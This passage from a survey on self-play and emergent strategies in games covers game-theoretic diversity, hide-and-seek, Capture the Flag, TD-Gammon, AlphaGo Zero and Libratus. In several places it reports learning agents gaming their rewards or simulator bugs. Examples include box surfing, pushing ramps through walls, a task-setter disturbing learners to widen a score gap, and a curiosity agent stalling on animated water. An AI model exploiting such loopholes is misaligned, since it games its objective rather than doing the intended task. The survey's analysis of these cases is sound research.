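In all nine games, the groups were largest at middle skill levels. In Blotto, where players divide a budget among several battlefields, the groups instead kept growing with skill, because a strong player has to be unpredictable about which battlefield gets the most. A simplified form of poker behaved like Blotto, so the spinning top may describe games of open information better than games of bluff.

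The samples limit what the results prove. The board games were tiny, and the players were search programs rather than people. The StarCraft players all came from AlphaStar's training, in which later agents learned to beat earlier ones, so the oldest agents may lose because of how the later ones were trained. Czarnecki and colleagues say that the StarCraft results describe AlphaStar's training more than the game itself.

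Evidence from human games also supports this. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, analysed more than a billion games from two internet chess servers. Circles were most common at ratings of about 1300 to 1700 and rarer above and below. Sanjaya and colleagues think circles explain why so many players get stuck at this level, since a player who learns to beat one style may start losing to another. But circles and players both being concentrated in this range doesn't show that one causes the other. *JiangJun* (2023), on a program for Xiangqi (Chinese chess), also found a spinning top in real games.

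### Why variety should widen and then narrow

Suppose a game's strategies of middling strength include rock, paper and scissors, and a stronger strategy, X, beats all three. If a learner only has to beat rock, paper works as well as X, so the learner may cycle through the three without ever finding X. If it has to beat all three at once, only X works.

Czarnecki and colleagues proved a general version. If the training population contains every member of one of the groups described above, any strategy that beats them all belongs to a stronger group. In an idealised game where each layer beats all the layers below it, a population as large as the widest layer is enough to reach the top. Above the widest layer, fewer opponents are enough because the layers get smaller.

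To test this, they started with the weakest players in each sample and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with a player that beat the population on average. They always chose the weakest such player so that the population could not improve by luck. Small populations cycled through strategies without reaching the best ones. Populations above a certain size, which varied by game, almost always reached the best strategies. No population size helped in a purely cyclic game, and one player was enough in a game where results followed ratings exactly.

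A designer cannot look up the size of the widest layer. Finding it would require searching the whole game, and anyone who could do that could solve the game.

A program that starts from weak play should go through a period when many styles are viable, then one when fewer are. A program that starts from human games or uses a powerful search begins at a higher skill level. This may be why AlphaZero could train against only its current self, while AlphaStar needed a large population. For the same reason, AlphaZero may have skipped much of the variety at intermediate skill levels.

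A narrow layer near the top could still consist entirely of strategies no person has tried, because a layer's width is the number of styles that coexist there, whether or not people have played them.

One recent experiment fits the prediction of narrowing. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. In each round, the system evolved a new program to beat all the earlier winners. Over many rounds, the programs got better against human-written programs they had not met in training, and programs from separate runs behaved more and more alike.

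Training against old opponents in the longer runs produced generalists, while a single round against one fixed opponent produced specialists. Together, the single-round programs could beat or draw with 283 of 294 human-written programs, but a typical one beat only about 28% of them.

The method may cause some of the convergence. As old winners accumulate, each new one changes the task less, so the problem stays nearly the same in later rounds. The language model had also learned from human text, and tendencies from that training could have pushed separate runs in the same direction.

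### What an equilibrium leaves out

In a two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium, because every round before the last adds a strategy it didn't already have. If both sides have the same options, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will, on average, at least break even against anyone. This guarantee covers how strong the strategies are, but not whether they are varied or new.

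The equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, while always playing paper would win every time. Training that aims only for equilibrium doesn't reward finding ways to exploit bad players. Lanctot and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in a small version of poker, where fictitious play ended up harder to exploit than their population methods but won less against fixed opponents.

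Balduzzi and colleagues give a starker example, in which any game with rich strategies gains a button that forces a draw. Both players pressing the button is now an equilibrium, which a learner can find at once. The old strategies and counter-strategies still exist, but a learner that responds only to the equilibrium gains nothing by looking for them.

Training can also produce a long list of new strategies that contain no new idea. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, describe a game in which two players each pick a number up to some limit. The bigger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is bigger by exactly one. The best response to 7 is 8, the best response to 8 is 9, and so on. Each new strategy beats everything the learner has seen, but it is only the next number up. With twenty binary digits, there are about a million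 numbers, and double oracle typically has to go through a large share of them before it reaches the top.

This is a worst case, and Zhang and Sandholm note that in practice double oracle often needs only tens or hundreds of rounds, even in very large games. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, traced the problem to how the algorithm picks its next opponent. For any rule that uses only results within the current population, there is a game in which the algorithm either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. In one such game, with 100 strategies and an equilibrium that uses three of them, a rule of this kind needs at least 99 rounds, while one that uses knowledge of the whole game needs at most five.

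Zhang, Yang and colleagues address this by training several candidates and keeping the one that makes the whole population hardest to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, a population with only rock loses 1 point per game to a good opponent. Adding paper allows a mixture of one third rock and two thirds paper, which loses only 1/3, and adding scissors brings the loss to zero. In experiments on several games, their method got closer to equilibrium in fewer training rounds than earlier versions of PSRO. It is better at finding strong strategies, but it still doesn't reward a strategy just for being different.

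All these proofs assume exact best responses, but a neural network provides only approximate ones. A program can therefore stop improving even when a winning reply exists, because its training failed to find it. Researchers beat strong Go programs by surrounding their stones in a circle, a plan the programs' training had not prepared them for.

### More players and shared goals

With three or more players, or when players share some goals, an equilibrium strategy isn't guaranteed to do well with unfamiliar players. A driver who learned well where everyone keeps left will still crash where everyone keeps right. Many conventions like this, such as which signal means "go", are arbitrary.

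Lanctot and colleagues tested how well agents play with partners from other training runs. They trained pairs of agents in simple games, repeated each experiment changing only the random seed, and then matched agents from different runs. In laser tag, where agents score by hitting each other with a beam, the original pairs earned 30.44 points together on the smallest map, while mixed pairs earned 20.03, a loss of 34%. On the largest map the loss was 72%. There was almost no loss in an apple-collecting game and a pathfinding game, probably because the agents hardly needed to coordinate.

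Training against a mixture of other agents cut the laser-tag losses to between 5.5% and 15%. A single equilibrium would not have been the right target, because when a game has several equilibria, a learner that responds to only one of them becomes good at that one.

### Looking for variety on purpose

If reaching an equilibrium doesn't produce variety, a designer can reward variety directly, but it is hard to decide what counts. Balduzzi and colleagues measure variety by results, so two copies of scissors count as one strategy. They also leave out weak strategies, because they aren't interested in "agents that lose in new and surprising ways". Their measure adds up how much the members of the equilibrium mixture beat one another. It is 1/3 for rock, paper and scissors, and 0 for any population in which one player beats all the others.

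"Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games" introduces a method that trains each agent against the opponents it already beats or ties with, so that agents stay different from one another. In rock-paper-scissors, training rock to do better against paper would make it more like scissors, and if all three were trained this way they would soon be alike. In Blotto and a related game, the method produced stronger populations than self-play, fictitious play or training against the population's equilibrium mixture. But in games where every agent is vulnerable to some special trick, it can fill the population with agents whose tricks each work against only one opponent.

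Later work has broadened the search but has not removed the limits on the guarantees. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) argue that self-play looks for the most robust strategy, not for all the ways to win. Their system builds a collection of strategies for each side. In a game of cat and mouse, it fixes several mice, looks for many different cats that catch each one, and then picks some of those cats as opponents for the next mice. Earlier versions picked cats that moved differently, while the new version holds a tournament and picks cats that differ in which mice they struggle to catch. In three simple games, including Pong, this gave better and more varied strategies. But the designers still chose which features of behavior the search should vary.

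Keeping both sides learning is hard. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025), which introduced the earlier version of this system, warns that one side may collapse or both may settle into an equilibrium and stop changing. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) reports a simulation of attackers and defenders in which each side's progress soon stalled when the other stopped learning. When both learned, they kept changing without settling. In the paper's example, attacks from the side lead defenders to spread out, attacks in formation lead them to concentrate, and then the sequence starts again. The paper presents this as a desirable form of open-ended learning. By the standard of Leibo and colleagues, the cycle is only a larger game of rock-paper-scissors unless something new enters it.

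*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) argues that harder tasks and stronger agents are not enough to tell the difference, and that researchers should check whether the agent has gained new building blocks that it can reuse in other tasks. It favors a small set of blocks, because otherwise every narrow trick would count as one. A learner in the bigger-number game could add a million strategies and need only one block, "pick one more than the last".

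## Training experiments in simulated worlds

Several research teams have let learners compete in small simulated worlds and recorded which strategies appeared and in what order. In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the objects and rewards, so they can easily spot strategies they did not ask for. It is harder to tell whether a strategy is new to people. People already played Capture the Flag, but the researchers designed most of the other contests for their experiments, so those have no earlier records of play to search.

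### Creatures competing for a cube

Karl Sims, in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, shows simulated animals built from jointed blocks that walk, swim and fight over a green cube. In the cube contests, which Sims published in 1994, two creatures started on opposite sides of the cube and had eight seconds to get control of it. If d₁ is a creature's final distance from the cube and d₂ is its rival's, the creature's basic score was

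1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂).

A creature that ended 1 unit away while its rival ended 3 units away scored 1.5, and the rival scored 0.5. A creature could therefore raise its score by getting closer or by keeping its rival away.

Sims's program evolved the creatures, which did not learn from experience. It typically kept the best fifth of 300 creatures and bred the next generation from them, randomly changing their bodies and the circuits that controlled their muscles. Some lineages evolved to reach for the cube, others to roll to it or fall on top of it. When both sides could reach it, new tactics appeared, such as pushing the rival away or covering the cube. In a final round among the best creatures, the overall winner knocked the cube aside with one arm and caught it with the other.

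These arms races were unreliable. In some runs, one side never found a way to counter the other's strategy. Most creatures also moved the same way whatever their rival did, so adaptation happened over generations rather than during a contest.

Sims had to close loopholes too. A tall creature could win by toppling onto the cube, so Sims made taller creatures start further back. His web page links to outtakes that show "unexpected methods of cheating".

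### Wrestlers and penalty takers

Bansal and colleagues trained neural networks to control simulated bodies of fixed design, either a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid, and to react to an opponent. In the sumo contest, the winner earned 1,000 points and the loser lost 1,000. Both lost 1,000 for a draw, so an agent gained nothing by settling for one.

The humanoids learned a stable fighting stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In another run, one wrestler learned to charge, and the other learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. In the penalty shootout, the kicker moved quickly left and right near the ball to fool the keeper. People have long known all these tricks, but none of them were written into the rewards. Different runs often produced different tricks, so a single run can miss some of what a contest can produce.

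The agents' early rewards for basics such as standing might have caused these results, so Bansal and colleagues trained other agents that kept receiving those rewards throughout. These agents just collected the rewards. The wrestlers stood up and moved to the middle of the ring, the keeper stayed upright without defending, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. They lost to the agents whose basic rewards had been phased out. The agents needed the early rewards to get started, but competition produced the more interesting skills.

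The best choice of training opponents depended on the body. Humanoid wrestlers won 25% of their games against rivals trained in other ways if they had trained against only the newest version of their opponent, and 63% if they had trained against versions drawn from the more recent half of training. Ants did best with opponents drawn from the whole of training. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant is still a useful opponent in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid falls over in a few steps.

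Researchers tested whether wrestling skills carried over to another task by exposing a humanoid trained in sumo to simulated wind, which it had never encountered. In the weakest wind, it stayed up for an average of 372 out of 500 possible time steps, compared with 179 for an agent that had only learned to walk. In the strongest wind, the averages were closer, at 123 and 95. The skill carried over, but to a similar problem, since a gust of wind is much like a shove from an opponent.

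### Capture the Flag and evolved rewards

Jaderberg's team at DeepMind studied a video game in which two teams try to carry each other's flags home. The layout changed from game to game, and the agents saw only the screen and the points on the scoreboard. A match lasted five minutes and involved thousands of actions, and an agent rewarded only for winning learned nothing.

The team's solution had two levels. On the first, each agent learned to collect as much as possible of its own internal reward,

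the expected sum of γᵗ · w(ρₜ) over the match,

where ρₜ stands for the scoreboard points at time t, w is the value the agent puts on them, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. There were thirteen kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, which sends that player back to base.

The second level, population-based training, adjusted w. Thirty agents trained together, each learning from its own reward, and the procedure replaced those that won too rarely with altered copies of better ones. Suppose one agent's reward for picking up flags is so large that it never defends, while another agent also has a penalty for losing its own flag. If the second agent wins more matches, its w spreads through the population with small random changes.

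Early in the 450,000 games, agents valued picking up the enemy flag highly. Later, that value fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture both doubled. Near the end, agents defended their home base more often, which is consistent with the larger penalty.

To avoid relying on what observers noticed, the team used software that sorted short stretches of play into 32 kinds of behavior. One of these, waiting in the enemy base for the flag to reappear, is a well-known tactic among human players. It appeared early, but only in agents whose networks worked on both a fast and a slow time scale. Another, following a teammate who carried the flag, became common halfway through training and then mostly disappeared, so a study of only the finished agents would have missed it.

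A pair of these agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of human players. This lead came partly from better strategy and partly from speed and accuracy. The agents reacted to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, against 559 for the humans, and 80% of their tags hit, against 48%. They still won more often than humans when Jaderberg's team reduced their accuracy to the human level, but the win rate alone is weak evidence of how inventive they were. The team also found it hard to keep the thirty agents different from one another, which limits how many strategies such a population can hold at once.

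### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), one to three hiders and one to three seekers shared an arena with randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes, and two movable ramps. At least three of the boxes were long enough to serve as wall panels. An agent could move, grab a nearby object, or lock an object in place, and only that agent's team could unlock it.

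Each game lasted 240 time steps. The seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, every hider earned +1 at each step if the seekers could see none of them and −1 otherwise. The seekers earned the opposite. Agents also lost 10 points for going too far outside the 18-metre square. They earned no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

One neural network controlled all the agents, but each agent acted only on what it could see and remember. During training, a second network estimated future rewards using information about the whole arena. Without this full view, agents trained with the same amount of computation got no further than the third of the six stages below.

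The game counts come from Baker and colleagues, apart from the last, which Quanta Magazine reported.

| Stage | Strategy | Games played so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | early in training |
| 2 | Hiders build forts by moving boxes together or against walls and locking them | about 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers push a ramp to the fort, climb it and jump in | about 100 million |
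| 4 | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them before building | about 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the fort | about 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock every box before building their fort | 458 million |

Baker and colleagues repeated the experiment from three random starts and saw the same progression each time. The counts are approximate. They also report that their standard setup took 132.3 million games, or 34 hours of training, to reach stage 4.

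The seekers needed 75 million games to learn to counter forts, but the hiders needed only 10 million to learn to counter ramps. The seekers then needed another 270 million to learn to ride boxes. A seeker has to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box, grab it and steer it. The early steps earn no reward unless the seeker completes the last ones.

A new strategy did not always bring a better score. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock them all. Hiders did divide the labor, as Baker and colleagues say, but teams of two locked only 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked only 36% more.

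The score is a poor guide to the stages, so Baker and colleagues identified them by watching games and tracking figures such as how far the ramps moved. These figures are ambiguous because a ramp can move far whether a seeker is using it or a hider is taking it away. They expect judging by eye to become impractical in larger worlds.

### What the stages depended on

The progression needed a lot of computing. The standard setup updated its network on batches of 64,000 short pieces of play. Halving the batch barely changed the number of games needed, but OpenAI reported that runs with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 never reached stage 4 in the games allowed. So when a small experiment finds no interesting strategies, its scale may be the reason.

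Baker and colleagues also reduced the amount of random variation between games, with these results.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | random | none | 2 |
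| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | fixed | none | 2 |

In the fifth and sixth setups, the hiders ran away and carried boxes as shields instead of building proper forts. Baker and colleagues conclude that variety helps agents discover tools, even though it gives them more situations to learn.

The table supports a narrower conclusion. Fixing the team size and the boxes caused no losses while the random walls remained. Losses began when the walls were removed. A hider who can use an existing wall needs fewer boxes for a fort, so removing the walls reduced both variety and building material, and it is unclear how much each contributed to the losses.

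Smaller design choices, such as changing the minimum number of long boxes or giving each agent its own lock instead of a team lock, could also greatly increase the number of games needed.

### Curiosity instead of competition

Agents can also explore without opponents if they receive a reward for novelty. Baker and colleagues tried a simple version that gives the agent a reward of 0.1/√N, where N is the number of times it has visited the current state. The reward falls from 0.1 on the first visit to 0.01 on the hundredth, so the agent keeps looking for states it has rarely seen.

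When a state included only the positions of the boxes, the agents moved around a lot and pushed the boxes far. When it also included the boxes' rotation and speed, the agents moved them much less. The more details a state includes, the easier it is to reach a new one without doing anything interesting. A more advanced curiosity method did only slightly better when given the full description of the world. To get useful behavior this way, a person had to decide in advance which details were worth exploring.

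*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behavior, describes an agent in the video game *Pokémon Red* that earned a reward whenever the screen looked new. The agent left the first room quickly, then stopped in the starting town to watch the animated water and flowers, which kept producing new screens. Its developer raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent moved on.

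An opponent makes some changes to the world matter more than others. Moving a box is useful if it blocks a seeker's view, and the agents learned this without a reward for moving boxes. But the designers' scoring rule rewarded staying out of sight, which naturally leads to seeking shelter, so the comparison is not entirely between guidance and no guidance. Movement is also only a rough measure of whether behavior is useful.

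### Did the skills carry over?

The team then gave the hide-and-seek agents five new tasks in the same kind of world and let them keep learning. The team compared these agents with ones that had trained on curiosity and ones that started from scratch.

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks: returning to a starting point after locking a box, working out the right order to lock four boxes, and putting boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the curious agents at remembering how many boxes had gone behind a wall on each side. When building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than agents that had started from scratch and ended up no better.

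The shelter result is awkward because the agents had played hundreds of millions of games in which forts were central. Baker and colleagues think the skills were too entangled with the rest of the game to reuse. They got a similar result when they tested agents from each of the six stages. On the building tasks, agents from stage 1, before any tool use, did about as well as later ones. Memory did improve, with stage 6 agents scoring 20% better than stage 1 agents at returning to their starting point.

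The agents coped better with small variations of the original game, where adding a few extra hiders, ramps or boxes reduced the hiders' reward only gradually. The hiders had learned to build forts in hide-and-seek, but there is only weak evidence that they had learned to build in general. Speaking to Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Marc Toussaint similarly asked whether such work produces agents adapted to one niche or agents that can solve problems they have never met, as people and higher animals can.

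### Were the strategies already in the world?

The designers supplied ramps for getting over walls, boxes that could be locked in place, and time for the hiders to lock them before the seekers could move. It is reasonable to say that people set a puzzle and the agents solved it through training. The team expected the forts, and the ramp strategies did not surprise them.

The ramps are the weakest example of invention because they came ready-made. Igor Mordatch, a member of the team, argued that the agents had taught themselves to make their own tools, which fairly describes the forts they assembled from parts but not the ramps. Danny Lange of the video game company Unity, who was not involved in the work, asked whether agents like these would one day invent a ladder. They could not do so in this arena, because they had no way to join two objects or change the shape of one. Baker and colleagues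 call the space of strategies "inherently bounded" and doubt that it holds more than the six they saw.

On the other hand, a strategy can be new even if the rules always allowed it, as in Go. Its novelty depends on how much the designers guided the agents toward it, and here they gave little guidance. None of the rewards involved objects, and the agents had to find whole sequences of actions that brought a benefit only at the end.

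The team's other experiments show that the agents were doing more than following a path built for them. In a simpler arena with one fixed room, the hiders faced the same problem as in the main arena but could not lock the ramp. They adapted by dragging it into the room and then blocking the doors with boxes.

In another variation, three hiders had to protect food scattered across the floor from two seekers, with seven long boxes available. The researchers hoped for a large fort around the food, but to their surprise, the hiders instead used the preparation period to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in. Two hiders pushed while the third waited at a distance and then brought a box to close the trap. When the researchers penalised hiders throughout the game for going near the walls, the hiders used a long box to push the seekers from further away, although this took twice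 as much training to appear.

People already know the general ideas of barricades, ramps and traps, so these strategies don't show that self-play produces ideas people have never had. The agents did find them without human examples, and the designers had not planned for the food trap, although they had supplied the objects used in it.

### Does exploiting a quirk count as invention?

Box surfing is the best candidate for a new strategy, and it works only because of how the simulation handles movement. A person who stands on a cart and pulls on it goes nowhere, because the pull and the push of their feet cancel out. In the simulation, an agent moves by applying a force to itself without pushing against anything, even when it is off the ground. An agent that holds on to the box beneath it therefore takes the box along.

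The agents found other gaps in the simulation too. In an early version of the arena, which had no edges, hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards with it forever, out of the seekers' sight. The designers then added boundaries and the penalty for leaving. Hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at a particular angle, so that it went through the wall and out of the game. Packt Hub, a technology news site, cites OpenAI's account that seekers could launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at a certain angle.

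One view is that these are software errors and that finding them is not invention. Dharna and colleagues classify box surfing as a weakness in the environment and say that the designers wanted strategies that a person might try and that don't rely on flawed physics. Baker and colleagues list it among the "unwanted behaviors" that better environments should prevent. A seeker's discovery shows how one simulator works, but a real robot could not use it.

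The opposite view is that box surfing counts as a new strategy, because nothing in the agents' world marked some rules as intended and others as mistakes. The force that moved the box was as much a part of that world as the wall that blocked their view. People also win by using rules in ways the rule-makers did not foresee. When Dick Fosbury went over the high-jump bar backwards in 1968, the rules allowed it, though nobody had written them with that jump in mind. Box surfing also took more than stumbling on a glitch, since the seekers had to combine climbing a ramp, moving a box and using the odd rule about force in one plan.

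Both views are partly right. The designers did not specify box surfing, and in Boden's terms it was new to the agents and, as far as anyone knows, to history. But a newly built game has no history, so it is easy to be first. The food trap is better evidence that self-play can find ideas that matter beyond one program. It exploited the preparation period, which the designers had included on purpose, and it would still make sense with realistic physics.

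The number of stages also depends on which quirks people fix. The team stopped the endless running but left in box surfing, which accounts for stages 5 and 6. Without box surfing, the progression might well have ended at stage 4, where the team originally expected it to end.

Programs can also find quirks without opponents. Dharna and colleagues describe researchers who wanted a simulated humanoid to find as many ways of walking as possible. Normally, a trial ended when the robot's body dropped too low. When the researchers removed that rule, the robot immediately fell over and learned to slide along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. Earlier, a different kind of algorithm had made a six-legged robot flip onto its back and move without using its feet. Surprising solutions are common whenever a program searches hard, so they are weak evidence that competition produced them.

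Dharna and colleagues nonetheless conclude that reward-driven learning can create new knowledge, because it can favor strategies that earn reward even if no person has used them. They say the same process produces both the discoveries and the exploits. Their main evidence for the discoveries comes from games such as Go and poker, where new strategies could be compared with centuries or decades of human play.

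### Experiments since 2019

*AgentGarten* (2026) describes a new version of hide-and-seek with agents built on a large AI model already trained on web data. One hider prepared the arena, and then one seeker took its turn. The agents saw only pictures of what was in front of them and acted by writing short programs. After every five games, each side reviewed its play and added lessons to notes for the next agents to read.

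The hiders built a shelter by round 4 and the seekers used a ramp by round 10, which is roughly 20 and 50 games, compared with 25 million and 100 million in the 2019 experiment. The researchers warn that these figures don't directly compare efficiency, because their agents already knew what tools and ramps are for. The model's training data may even have included descriptions of the 2019 experiment. The new agents still had to work out how to apply a familiar idea, for example by noticing that a jump had fallen short and moving the ramp closer. The 2019 experiment is more informative about where strategies come from, since its agents started with random networks.

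Other researchers have tried to keep new challenges coming by changing the world as the agents improve. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) reviews several such systems. POET, from 2019, evolves agents and their environments together, aiming to invent and solve new problems indefinitely. But it needs a great deal of computing and has no clear way to apply what its agents have learned to unfamiliar tasks. OMNI-EPIC uses a language model to propose tasks that are interesting and just within reach, and writes new environments as code, so it works only where the simulation lets a program build new worlds.

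Pantè and colleagues use a model that watches videos of the agents' games and picks the next task. In one StarCraft battle that the agents had never won, the model chose to keep training on the same task, and the win rate rose to about 80%. The video showed that the agents were close to a winning strategy, which the score alone could not show. However, the model could only choose from a list of existing battles.

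These systems get new problems by adding or switching tasks. There is still no clear case of competition in a simulated physical world continuing to produce new kinds of strategy while the objects and rules stay the same. Baker and colleagues added random variation, which helped agents reach the six stages but did not produce a seventh.

Letting a program design the world also creates new quirks to exploit. In a system called PAIRED, one program sets tasks for two learners and gets a higher reward when the stronger learner does much better than the other, which is meant to produce tasks that are hard but possible. Dharna and colleagues describe a related experiment in which the task-setting program could disturb the learners while they worked. It came to make the task easier for the learner it was supposed to favor, so the gap in their scores grew without either learner having to become more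 skilled.

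## Strategies that expert players found in trained systems' games

People have played backgammon, Go and poker for generations, unlike OpenAI's version of hide-and-seek, so strong players can tell which of a program's moves look strange. Most claims that a program found something new in these games rest on such judgments. An expert's judgment is stronger evidence if the expert had no part in building the program or later changed their own play. Searching old games for the same moves would provide even stronger evidence, but few people have done this.

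### Backgammon openings

In backgammon, two players roll dice to race fifteen checkers each in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker hits it and sends it back to the start of its route. Two or more checkers on the same point are safe and block the opponent.

TD-Gammon, the program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s, learned by playing both sides. Its neural network estimated the result to expect from a position, and the program played whichever move led to the highest estimate. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the rule for changing the network's weights w after each move:

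change in w = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) · Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ, summed over k = 1 to t.

Yₜ is the estimate at move t, α is a small step size, and ∇Yₖ is the change in the weights that would raise the estimate at move k. If the game looks better after a move than before it, training raises the earlier estimates. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction reaches. With λ at 0.5, the position one move earlier gets half the correction and the one before that a quarter. At the end of the game, the real result replaces the next estimate.

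TD-Gammon always played its top-rated move, without the deliberate randomness used in AlphaGo Zero's training. Dice rolls provided variety by forcing it into positions it would not have chosen. Tesauro notes that earlier self-play programs for checkers and Go, which have no dice, had sometimes settled into bad strategies that worked only when the programs played themselves.

Tesauro's first networks received only the positions of the checkers. Within a few thousand games they learned to hit, to avoid leaving lone checkers and to build safe points, as beginners' books recommend. After 200,000 games, the best of them played about as well as Neurogammon, his earlier program trained on expert games. The full TD-Gammon also received Neurogammon's hand-designed inputs and became much stronger. Those inputs encoded experts' ideas about the game, so TD-Gammon had some human help in producing its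 best-known results.

Those results concern the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1, where the player must decide how to use the 1. For about thirty years, nearly all experts moved a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point, a play called slotting. It leaves a lone checker on a valuable point, and 15 of the opponent's 36 possible rolls hit it. If the opponent misses, the player can add a second checker to make a strong block. The alternative is splitting, which moves one of the player's two rearmost checkers from the 24 point to the 23 point.

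In 1992 Bill Robertie, a former world champion, published an article with TD-Gammon's analysis, which rated splitting higher than slotting. A few top players tried splitting and did well in tournaments, and others followed. Tesauro reports that by 1995 almost all tournament players split instead of slotting.

The analysis was a rollout, in which a program plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice and averages the results. TD-Gammon did the rollout itself, so a weakness in its play could have biased the results. Tesauro argues that even rollouts by programs of intermediate strength had proved reliable for most decisions of this type. The tournament results are a more independent check, although the first players to try the new opening were already among the best, so their results may partly reflect their skill.

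Splitting was almost certainly not a new move, since there are only a few sensible ways to play a 2-1, but TD-Gammon changed how highly experts valued it. It also changed their view of a harder case from the final of the 1988 World Cup, when Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4. He used half the roll to hit an enemy checker and the other half to build a blocking point, and three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon made the same hit but used the rest of the roll to advance two defensive checkers from the 21 point to the 17 point, which experts considered a worse place for them. The estimated gain from its rollout was nearly a tenth of a point per game, a large margin for a single decision. Experts began to value the 17 point more highly in general.

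Robertie thought that TD-Gammon had found new strategies in at least a few cases. Kit Woolsey, another of the world's top players, went through dozens of its games and concluded that its judgment in vague positions was far better than his own, though people could still calculate better than it could in technical ones. Both players had evidence of the program's strength, because its latest version had finished one point behind Robertie in a 40-game series.

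### The joseki that AlphaGo Zero found and dropped

AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, so it had to discover any joseki (standard corner sequences) it played. Silver and colleagues showed when five joseki common in professional play first appeared during a three-day training run of 4.9 million games. A first appearance is weak evidence of discovery, because a short sequence can appear by chance among millions of games. They therefore also charted how often the program played each one.

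After ten hours of training, the program most often played a weak corner sequence. After 47 hours, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, in which a player places a stone three lines from both edges of a corner the opponent has begun to claim. Professionals often play this too, but the program later replaced the familiar continuation with a variation that Silver and colleagues describe as previously unknown.

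AlphaGo Zero learned to handle ladders only late in training, although they are one of the first things human beginners learn. A ladder is a zigzag chase that ends in capture unless the fleeing player has a stone in the way. Ladders are probably hard for a network to learn because they can run right across the board, so a stone far from the start can decide the outcome.

A network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, trained to predict human moves, was better at guessing professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a qualitatively different strategy. Part of the gap could instead arise because a network that predicts people well will also predict their mistakes.

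David Silver, who led the work, recalled in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that the program found all the joseki that humans play and then discarded some in favor of its own. The paper's main text documents only five. It also calls the later variations unknown without describing any search of game records. That description may rest on the memory of Fan Hui, a professional player and co-author, and Fairbairn's database search has shown that such memories can be unreliable. The evidence that the program rediscovered human joseki is therefore stronger than the evidence that it invented new ones, although professionals did go on to study and copy its corner play.

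### Poker moves with a bad reputation

In Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the others. Over four rounds of betting, a player can fold, call (match the current bet) or raise. In the no-limit version, a player can bet up to everything they have on the table.

Libratus, a program for two-player no-limit poker by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, learned without human games. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes its method, a form of counterfactual regret minimization. The program plays simulated hands against itself. At each decision, it calculates what the other actions would have earned and keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better each would have done.

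Suppose the program folds, calls and raises equally often, and that folding would earn 0, calling −100 and raising +50. The average is about −17, so the regret is about +17 for folding, −83 for calling and +67 for raising. In the standard version of the method, the program next ignores actions with negative regret and chooses among the others in proportion to their regret, so it raises four times as often as it folds. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all the strategies it has used approaches a Nash equilibrium.

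The game is too large for a program to treat every bet size separately, so Libratus chose from a limited set. Brown and Sandholm took most of the sizes from common choices in earlier poker programs, and an optimization algorithm picked some of the others. Libratus then learned through self-play when to use each size and with which hands.

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialized in two-player poker. It won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand). Every night, Libratus computed better replies to the bet sizes its opponents had used most often in the first betting round. The professionals thus influenced where it improved, but it did not learn by imitating them.

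Libratus's most surprising tactic was the overbet, a bet larger than the pot. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Brown said that people usually bet between $25 and $100 into a $100 pot, or perhaps $150 if they felt adventurous, while Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. An opponent with the second-best possible hand might then think for five minutes about whether to call.

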